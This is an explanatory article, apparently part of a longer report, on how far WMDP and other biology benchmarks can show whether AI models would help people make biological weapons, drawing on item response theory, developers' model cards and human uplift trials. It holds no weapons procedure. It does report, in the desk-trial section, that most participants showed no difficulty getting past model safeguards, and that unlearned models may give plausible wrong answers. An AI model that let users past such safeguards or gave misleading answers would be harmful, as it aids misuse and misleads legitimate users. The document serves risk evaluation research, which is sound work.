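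Saturation can also make the margin misleadingly narrow. If a leading model scores 98% on GSM8K and only 20 answers change, ten in each direction, the estimated change is zero, with a margin of 0.7 points. That would satisfy almost any tolerance, but the result covers only school arithmetic, which the model could probably still do after losing much of its harder mathematics.

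## What can a developer conclude from a high or low WMDP score?

Saturation is a problem for WMDP as well as GSM8K. The newest models answer about 90% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, so a developer who tests a strong new model can expect a high score.

Li and colleagues, who introduced WMDP, wrote that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. In their view, a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

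### Ruling out danger with a low score

To conclude from a low score that a model can't help an attacker, a developer has to assume three things:

1. The questions cover the knowledge an attacker would need.
2. The model's answers show what it knows.
3. The model can't look up what it doesn't know.

WMDP's coverage has gaps, some of them deliberate. Li and colleagues left out areas of dual-use biology that they could not safely list in public, as well as 122 questions they kept private. These gaps probably matter little for an ordinary model, since a model that never learned the background is unlikely to know the advanced material. They matter more after unlearning, because the developer has trained the model to forget WMDP's topics and may not have removed its knowledge of other dangerous ones. WMDP covers more routes to misuse than the private tests before it, but a low score is still little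 evidence about the topics it omits.

A model may also score below its ability, so SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* treats scores as lower bounds. The assumption that a model can't look things up is false for any model with web search. Even O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when given the right abstract.

A low score can still be useful evidence when these assumptions are only roughly true. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could substantially help an attacker. Suppose also that 95% of models that could help would score high on WMDP, and so would 70% of models that couldn't. Bayes' rule then gives:

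chance after a low score = (0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 4%

chance after a high score = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 25%

With these invented inputs, a low score cuts the chance that the model is harmful to a fifth of what it was, while a high score barely raises it. The pattern holds whenever most harmless models also score high.

Whether a 4% chance that the model is dangerous is low enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff helped write WMDP, stresses that clearing a dangerous model does far more harm than restricting a harmless one. At 4%, the developer should still restrict the model if the first mistake would be more than 24 times as harmful as the second (0.96 ÷ 0.04). For a possible pandemic, the ratio could easily be higher.

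### How developers use the test

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has published WMDP scores for four Grok models. The scores for Grok 4 and 4.20 come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, and those for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 come from its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) dates the release of Grok 4.5 to 8 July. The last column gives scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a harder set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. All figures are percentages.

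| | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cybersecurity | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 61 | 43 | – | 22 |
| Grok 4 | 87 | 83 | 79 | 55 |
| Grok 4.20 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 54 |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.9 | 87.3 | 83.2 | 65.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 90.1 | 67.4 |

The biology test has 1,273 questions, which gives each of the later scores a margin of error of nearly two points, so chance could account for all the differences among the last three models. The VCT score rose by 13 points across the same models. xAI may have changed its test settings between model cards, but a reader who saw only the WMDP scores would think the models had not improved at biology since April.

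xAI has drawn different conclusions from similar scores. In April it noted that Grok 4.20 matched or beat the human baselines on knowledge and on troubleshooting protocols, and it gave these results as its reason for adding filters that block restricted chemical and biological requests. In the Grok 4.5 card, it described the new model as having "solid but sub-threshold dual-use knowledge", which it took to mean limited practical help for someone already trained. It still used filters, and it said much the same about Grok 4.6.

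A WMDP score of 90% doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but it also isn't evidence that the model gives trained people only limited help. That evidence has to come from the other tests or from the thresholds. The biology section of the Grok 4.6 card refers to thresholds in a separate company document without giving the numbers, so a reader can't tell from it how close the model came to them. The claim about trained people also leaves out novices, who are most likely to lack the textbook knowledge that WMDP covers.

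Google used WMDP's biology and chemistry questions in its spring 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked that report against STREAM, a list of what developers should disclose about such tests, and found that Google's account of WMDP met at most 5 of 19 criteria, even with partial credit. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists WMDP beside virology and LAB-Bench questions, with a result below an "alert threshold" meant to catch early signs of danger. With so little disclosed about the test, outsiders have to take such a comparison between a result and a threshold largely on trust.

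Several developers have since stopped arguing that their models know too little to be dangerous. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, within about three months Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began saying that their strongest models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. They now rely on classifiers that block harmful replies and on preventing theft of the models' parameters. xAI's more reassuring language about Grok 4.5 and 4.6 is somewhat at odds with its statement about its strongest models.

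Anthropic adopted a stricter level of protection, which it calls ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer show that the model was safe without it. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company as saying that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". The company did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous.

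### Why scores stop moving near the top

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, explains why high scores carry so little information. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is from the same table of right and wrong answers. For a multiple-choice question, the usual formula is:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a right answer, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The floor, c, is the chance of a right answer for a model with almost no ability, which is 0.25 for blind guessing among four options. The table uses c = 0.25 and a = 1.

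| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Gain from one more unit of ability |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 29% | 5 points |
| 0 | 62.5% | 17 points |
| 1 | 80% | 11 points |
| 2 | 91% | 5 points |
| 3 | 96% | 2 points |

The same improvement adds 17 points when a question's difficulty matches the model's ability, but only 2 when the model's ability is already three units above the question's difficulty.

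We can use the Grok scores to roughly check whether this flattening explains xAI's results. If guessing contributes little to VCT and its questions also have a discrimination of 1, the rise from 54% to 67.4% is a gain of about 0.57 units. On WMDP biology questions of equal difficulty, that gain should have raised the score from 91% to about 95%, but xAI reported 90.0%.

So something else is probably holding the score down. Faulty questions could be the cause, because the formula lets a strong model approach 100%, but greater ability doesn't help with a question whose marked answer is wrong. If about 9% of WMDP's questions were faulty, as in GSM8K, scores could not rise much above 90%. But VCT questions often include images, so Grok may have become better at reading images without learning more virology. The test conditions may also have changed.

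Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, describe how to choose questions that still carry information. In the simpler version of the formula, with no guessing, the information in a question is:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

With a discrimination of 1, a question's information is 0.25 when the model has an even chance of being right, and about 0.045 when the model's ability is three units above the question's difficulty. A tester needs more than five questions that easy to learn as much as from one well-matched question. An adaptive test therefore estimates the model's ability after each answer and then picks the most informative question left.

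Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data that statisticians designed item response theory for. An exam board may have thousands of pupils, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 models for eight safety benchmarks. Models from one company also tend to share their mistakes.

The formula also assumes that every answer depends on the same single ability. Ai2, a research institute, built its BenchMIRT tool because this assumption is often false. In one safety benchmark, Ai2 found that some prompts mostly reflected safety and others mostly reflected general reasoning. About half of WMDP's cybersecurity questions require a model to interpret code or data, which makes that section an obvious candidate for the same analysis. A model could score higher on it by reasoning better,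 without knowing more about hacking.

### Questions that still separate models

A benchmark can be saturated for one group of models and useful for another. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) shows this with SWE-bench, a set of 500 programming tasks. The top ten systems all solved 285 of the tasks and all failed 51, so only the other 164 could distinguish between them. Across all 134 systems tested since 2023, however, the 336 tasks that all ten solved or all ten failed were better at separating stronger systems from weaker ones, with an average discrimination of 2.52 against 1.82 for the other 164.

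WMDP is of little use for ranking the latest Grok models, but it can still measure the effect of unlearning on a small model. The unlearning method RMU, for example, roughly halved Zephyr-7B's biology score.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026), Ellison, Lee and colleagues at the research organisation RAND used item response theory to study what biology benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. They found that many tasks are no longer informative, but others still distinguish between models. They also found that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risk.

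An average over all tasks can hide much of such a gain. On SWE-bench, a system that solved the 285 easy tasks and half of the 164 informative ones would score 73%. If it improved to three quarters of the informative tasks, its overall score would rise by only 8 points, while its score on the informative tasks would rise by 25 points. A biology benchmark with many easy questions would understate progress in the same way. However, which difficult tasks bear on real danger has to be decided on theoretical grounds. Item response theory can't identify them, because a question can be hard without being useful to anyone.

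Researchers can also learn from easy questions by comparing the content of models' answers, not just checking whether they are right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took questions that the three strongest reference models all answered correctly at the first attempt, and had judges compare the models' answers in pairs. The comparisons still helped to predict capability. Their advantage shrank when more models had to solve a question before it counted as saturated, especially in science, where answers tend to be short. A WMDP answer is a single letter, so judges would have no content to compare. Asking models to explain their choices would provide some, but some of the explanations would be hazardous to keep.

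### The case for a harder virology test

Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, looked at eight AI companies' biology tests and judged VCT substantially more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench. SecureBio's VCT consists of questions about what has gone wrong in complex virology experiments. Its writers aimed for questions whose answers aren't on the internet, and many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and rarely write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

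LAB-Bench covers general biology research, such as interpreting figures and planning genetic cloning. The organisation FutureHouse wrote its protocol questions by inserting errors into published laboratory procedures and asking models to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones people make, and they point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure. WMDP's questions often seemed to them like science-quiz questions, perhaps because its designers were mainly interested in unlearning.

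Two of Grok's results give reason to doubt that any single set of questions can measure laboratory skill. Between Grok 4.5 and 4.6, the score on LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions rose from 71.1% to 80.7%, but the score on open-ended questions, where the model had to name the most important mistake in a protocol, fell from 87.0% to 79.6%.

VCT has a lasting advantage over WMDP because its questions are closer to the problems that stop people in a laboratory. It was also far from saturated in June 2025, when Ho and Berg wrote, but that advantage is disappearing quickly as models improve. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as the experts. Grok 4.6's score of 67.4%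 is about three times the expert average.

A score three times as high doesn't make Grok three times as good at virology, because VCT's original format requires selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one. If a question has five statements, a person with a 75% chance of judging each one correctly gets the whole question right only 24% of the time, so experts can know a lot and still score in the twenties. xAI also warns that the human baselines probably understate how well specialists with experience of the exact problem could do.

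VCT's narrowness makes it less useful for ruling out danger, because a model could fail it and still have extensive knowledge of chemistry or computer attacks, which WMDP covers. VCT is more useful for judging how worrying a capable model is, though Ho and Berg have reservations even about this use. They say that beating experts on the test lends some credibility to the idea that models could help amateurs, but they remain sceptical of inferring real help from multiple-choice questions. They write that the meaning of good results on such tests is "highly ambiguous".

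Sceptics have two further objections. One is that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which no written question tests. Ho and Berg think this objection may be overstated, because expert virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above other obstacles. The other is that making a virus takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg reply that many people already have access to one. Even with these replies, a high score doesn't prove that a language model is dangerous. To show that, a developer needs evidence about the rest of an attack, which is why GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines past cases, a forecasting survey and expert interviews in a risk model that treats each stage separately.

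### Cheap evidence, repeated often

SecureBio accepts most of these criticisms but still defends benchmarks, which it ranks above purely theoretical arguments and below trials in which people attempt real laboratory tasks with and without AI. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, and running it on another model costs a fraction of that. A trial large enough to give a clear answer costs millions, and developers release new models much faster than anyone can repeat the trial. SecureBio compares benchmarks to the test-tube studies that drug companies run before they try a medicine on patients.

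SecureBio builds such tests, so it has an interest in the answer, but the argument about cost is hard to dispute. WMDP fits that argument well because it cost just over $200,000 to develop. The argument that benchmarks can rule out danger is a weaker defence of WMDP, because it works only for models that score low, and the leading models don't. It still applies to small models and to models that developers have filtered, provided the models can't search the web.

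SecureBio is careful about what it concludes from high scores. When it assessed a model before release, one version set new records on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests. SecureBio concluded only that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration", and it mentioned gaps in the model's dual-use knowledge as well as its strong reasoning.

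SecureBio thinks an old test keeps some value after it saturates. If researchers give some models both the old test and its harder successor, they can link the two and keep a continuous record of progress. Four Grok models have scores on both WMDP and VCT, but these scores are of little use for linking the tests because all four models were already near the top of WMDP. Giving VCT to models that score between 40% and 80% on WMDP would provide a better link, since scores on both tests might still change in that range. This would show how the two scores rise together, but a developer would still need other evidence of how either score relates to harm.

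## Do benchmark scores predict what people can do with a model's help?

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps people is to give it to some of them, withhold it from others, and compare how well they do the same task. Researchers call the increase in success "uplift". The control group works without the model but can use ordinary resources, usually internet search. Without a control group, researchers would credit the model with everything its users could have looked up.

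### A difference or a ratio

Write *p₁* for the share of people who succeed with the model and *p₀* for the share who succeed in the control group. Uplift can then be a difference or a ratio:

difference = *p₁* − *p₀*

ratio = *p₁* / *p₀*

These can rank two models in opposite orders, as some invented results show.

| | Control group | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4 |
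| Model Y | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |

Model X quadruples the success rate, from 1% to 4%, so 96% of its users still fail. If 1,000 people attempted each task, Model X would add 30 successes and Model Y would add 200. A large ratio may mean only that almost nobody succeeds without the model. However, an increase of three percentage points can still be too much if each success could start an epidemic.

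### From a correct answer to harm

A model's knowledge leads to harm only if several things happen:

1. The model knows something useful.
2. It tells the user instead of refusing.
3. The user asks the right questions and believes the right answers.
4. The user can carry out the work.
5. The user has the materials and equipment.

WMDP tests the first link, and only by asking the model to pick a background fact from four options. It is usually scored from the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters, which bypasses refusals, so the score doesn't measure the second link. A few questions touch on troubleshooting, which is relevant to the fourth link, but no person takes part in the test.

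This matters more as scores rise. Suppose a beginner wants to bake a loaf with a model's help, and the chances of getting through the five links are 90%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 50%. If the links are independent, the chance of a good loaf is their product, 3.6%. A model that answered every question about bread correctly would raise the first link to 100%, but the chance of a good loaf only to 4%. A model whose coaching doubled the fourth link would raise it to 7.2%. The leading models already answer about 90% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, so most of the remaining room for uplift is probably in links that WMDP doesn't test.

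### Trials at a desk

RAND ran one of the earliest controlled trials (Mouton and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigning 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and the trial was too small to show much. With 15 teams divided as evenly as possible, the gap would have to exceed about one standard deviation of the teams' scores to be significant.

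In Anthropic's planning trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the control group had only basic internet resources. In the 2025 trial of the Claude 4 models, the control group scored 25%. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues list the scores with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as 2.53 and 1.70 times the control group's, which implies about 63% and 42%. Anthropic's threshold for "significant additional risk" was five times the control group's score. Ho and Berg point out that this would be 125%, so no model could reach the threshold unless plans can score more than 100%. They also criticise Anthropic for not publishing its marking scheme, without which outsiders can't tell what a plan that scores 63% would achieve.

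Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues ran a trial at Amazon on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before the release of a model. The participants had at most some undergraduate training in the relevant science. One group planned with only internet search, and another used a model from the start. A third group used internet search on the first day and revised its plans with a model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

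The model-assisted plans sometimes received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the team confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. A model can therefore produce impressive instructions in a field where, by the trial's own standard, its users do no better than people with a search engine. However, no group spent a second day revising its plans without a model, so any improvement between the two days could come partly from the extra time.

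Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer coding tasks, each either with models or without. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours. Those with models could compare several, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

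Accuracy rose from about 5% in the control condition to just over 17% with models. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = [*p₁* / (1 − *p₁*)] / [*p₀* / (1 − *p₀*)]

The plain ratio is nearer 3.5, and the difference is about 12 points. That is still a large effect, but ten people supplied all the answers to the written tests, and some participants had experience testing language models.

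On VCT, the virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. On a test of practical work with human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half.

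Models made no significant difference on one task, a long virology design problem. Novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. The organisers had given both groups the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the advantage of having a model. If they are right, much of the models' help on other tasks may have come from finding the right information. But only 15 people attempted this problem, and the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

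The trial also gives evidence on whether users can get hazardous knowledge out of models. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. This figure came from automated coding of participants' notes, which also recorded a model refusal for 22% of participants in the control condition, where nobody was supposed to have a model. The exact percentage is therefore unreliable, though the safeguards evidently did not stop the participants.

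### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks, such as measuring small volumes of liquid and growing cells. Together, the tasks simulated making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, but taught no techniques beyond safety and told participants only what they had to achieve. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block hazardous replies.

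The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a margin of roughly 7.5 points either way. A gain of more than about six points is therefore unlikely, but the results are compatible with models more than doubling a novice's chance of success.

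Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Only nine people succeeded in total, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would detect a significant difference only about 36% of the time.

Partial progress gives some evidence of uplift. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025), but that comparison excludes dropouts, who may have differed between the groups. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval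 from 0.74 to 2.62.

An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared beginners who used ChatGPT o1 and the internet with beginners who used the internet alone. It was too small to give a statistically significant result.

### Why the desk and laboratory results differ

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
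| Time | Up to 13 hours per task | Up to 156 hours in total |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Leading models of mid-2025 |
| Measure of success | Accuracy on separate questions and tasks | Completion of three linked laboratory tasks |
| Success without and with models | About 5% and 17% | 6.6% and 5.2% |

The two trials used much the same models, so model age can't explain the gap between their results, though it better explains RAND's earlier result. The laboratory participants also had at least as many hours, but a failed attempt at growing cells uses up days, while someone at a desk can revise a wrong answer in minutes.

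The measure of success matters more. A novice in Zhang's trial earned credit for each right answer, while a novice in Hong's had to finish three difficult tasks, so help with one task might not change the final result. This difference also explains why the larger trial was less informative about its main outcome. Only nine people succeeded, and the precision of a success rate depends on the number of successes as well as the number of participants.

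The results only partly support the most obvious explanation, which is hands-on skill. Growing cells takes careful handling and a trained eye, but more than half of the control group managed it. Far fewer people completed a task that began with choosing materials and a method, which they could do at a desk.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, suggests that poor laboratory technique caused fewer of the failures on that task than first appeared. Hong's team had counted 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials as choosing correctly, yet only 12 finished the task. Many of the 56 had requested several wrong materials along with the right ones. Laboratory notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four chose the right materials but the wrong method.

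That leaves 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with the 21% success rate implied by the original count. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a faulty plan. Conversation transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice. The 41% may overstate how easy the hands-on part was, since people who planned correctly may also have been more careful workers. Even so, better advice might have helped many of those who failed.

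### What the model scores alone

A benchmark tests a model without a user, and a person using the model can score lower than the model does alone. The table compares percentage scores from Zhang and colleagues' trial for novices using models and for models alone.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3 | 41.1 (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3 | 49.2 |
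| LAB-Bench | 42.2 | 60.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8 | 21.1 (best model) |

On two of the tests, novices would have done much better by copying a good model's answers. But a novice can't easily tell which answers are good. In the trial, 83% of participants tried to verify the models' output, and about half were unsure what to make of differences between models' answers. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

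A user who doubts a model's answers can end up less accurate than the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model answers 60% of questions correctly and a novice alone answers 10% correctly. If the novice rejects a third of the model's answers at random and guesses instead, accuracy falls to about 43%. An expert who rejected mainly wrong answers would be more accurate than the model.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, is the only test on which people clearly added something. The evidence is thin because it comes from only 18 questions, with one participant on each, and because a few participants found exam questions posted in full online, which is why Zhang's team stopped collecting data on that test early.

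The gap between benchmark scores and what people could do with a model's help was wider in the laboratory. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Participants in Hong's trial could use o3 and several other leading models for eight weeks, but they were no more likely to complete the central tasks than people without models. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

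Hong and colleagues suggest that the way the tests are written is part of the problem. Experts write VCT's questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A beginner whose cultured cells are dying may not know which details matter, and may describe the problem so badly that even a model with the relevant knowledge gives poor advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled such prompts much worse than models from 2026 do. Newer models could therefore help novices more without having any more knowledge of biology, and WMDP scores would not reflect the change.

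### The case that benchmarks overstate the danger

On one reading of this evidence, physical work is the bottleneck, and high scores make models look more dangerous than they are. Hong's participants had a working laboratory, materials and eight weeks without interference, yet about 95% of those with access to a model still failed. An attacker would first have to obtain those same conditions. Ho and Berg note that even laboratory trials may overestimate uplift for this reason, or because the practice task is easier than the real one.

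Ordinary science shows a similar pattern. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Newer models still have trouble deciding what to do next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built *LabBench*, which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. A model sees the records the laboratory had at the time and must choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, with margins of error of about seven or eight points. One-sentence hints showed that the models had the necessary knowledge but often failed to apply it, a weakness that a test of stored facts would miss. Everyday data is also messier than test data, and OpenAI's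 *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) warns that tests built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results.

### The case that they understate it

The opposite reading is that uplift can grow while WMDP scores stay flat, because WMDP tests isolated facts and models now plan, search and troubleshoot. The laboratory trial used models that are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and expect greater uplift in future trials.

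Developers' own trials have given similar results. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which people wrote virology protocols. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, reports that participants averaged 6.6 critical failures with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The summary gives a mean score of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for the best condition, but accounts of the control score differ, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. A protocol with four critical failures would probably not work, although someone who could test it and ask for corrections might fix some of the failures.

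*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results that Anthropic reported in November 2026 from an exercise in which teams of experts used Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports, up from 8.4 days for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Both results are estimates, and participants may misjudge what they could have done alone. A control group would measure this directly. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic's card for the model describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

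It may also be a mistake to focus on novices, who need the most help. A trained biologist can already do the physical work and spot bad advice. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development. Anthropic also believes that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

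The physical bottleneck is real, but Hong's trial is weaker evidence for it than the headline result suggests, because so many participants failed with a faulty plan. The trial supports the narrower conclusion that mid-2025 models gave beginners far less help in a laboratory than their test scores implied. Ho and Berg add that trials can underestimate uplift when they are shorter than a real attempt or when participants are less determined than a real attacker. Only another laboratory trial, with current models and some experienced participants, could show how much the help models give has changed.

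### The trial that is missing

Testing claims about unlearning and data filtering requires comparing people who use a modified model with people who use the original. No published trial appears to have done this. The closest comparison is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), where novices scored 0.4 with the company's open-weight model Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. The sample was tiny and the difference was not statistically significant. The two models also differ in design, training and how readily they refuse requests, so even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of missing knowledge.

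Without such a trial, nobody knows how much a given fall in WMDP score reduces uplift. Uplift could fall proportionally less than the score, because users can look up facts the model lacks. Suppose a model can supply 90% of the facts a task requires, and filtering cuts this to 45%. If the user can find half of the missing facts, they have 95% of the facts before filtering and 72.5% after it. Halving the facts the model can supply therefore reduces the facts available for the task by less than a quarter.

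Unlearning could also reduce uplift more than we would expect from the score. Some unlearned models invent answers, and a beginner who believes them may waste weeks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that plausible but wrong answers deter misuse better than refusals, which prompt people to look elsewhere. Such answers would also mislead students who ask for legitimate reasons.

A trial would need three groups: one with the original model, one with the modified model and one with only the internet. Suppose their success rates were 50%, 45% and 20%. The original model's uplift over the internet alone would be 30 points, and the modification would have removed 5 of them, or one sixth, however far the WMDP score had fallen. The trial would need about 1,560 people per group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant 5-point difference. If the modification removed all 30 points, about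 40 people per group would be enough.

Researchers could run the smaller version on a harmless subject. Li and colleagues have published practice materials for making a model unlearn economics. Students could attempt the same economics assignment with the original model, the model after unlearning, or a search engine.
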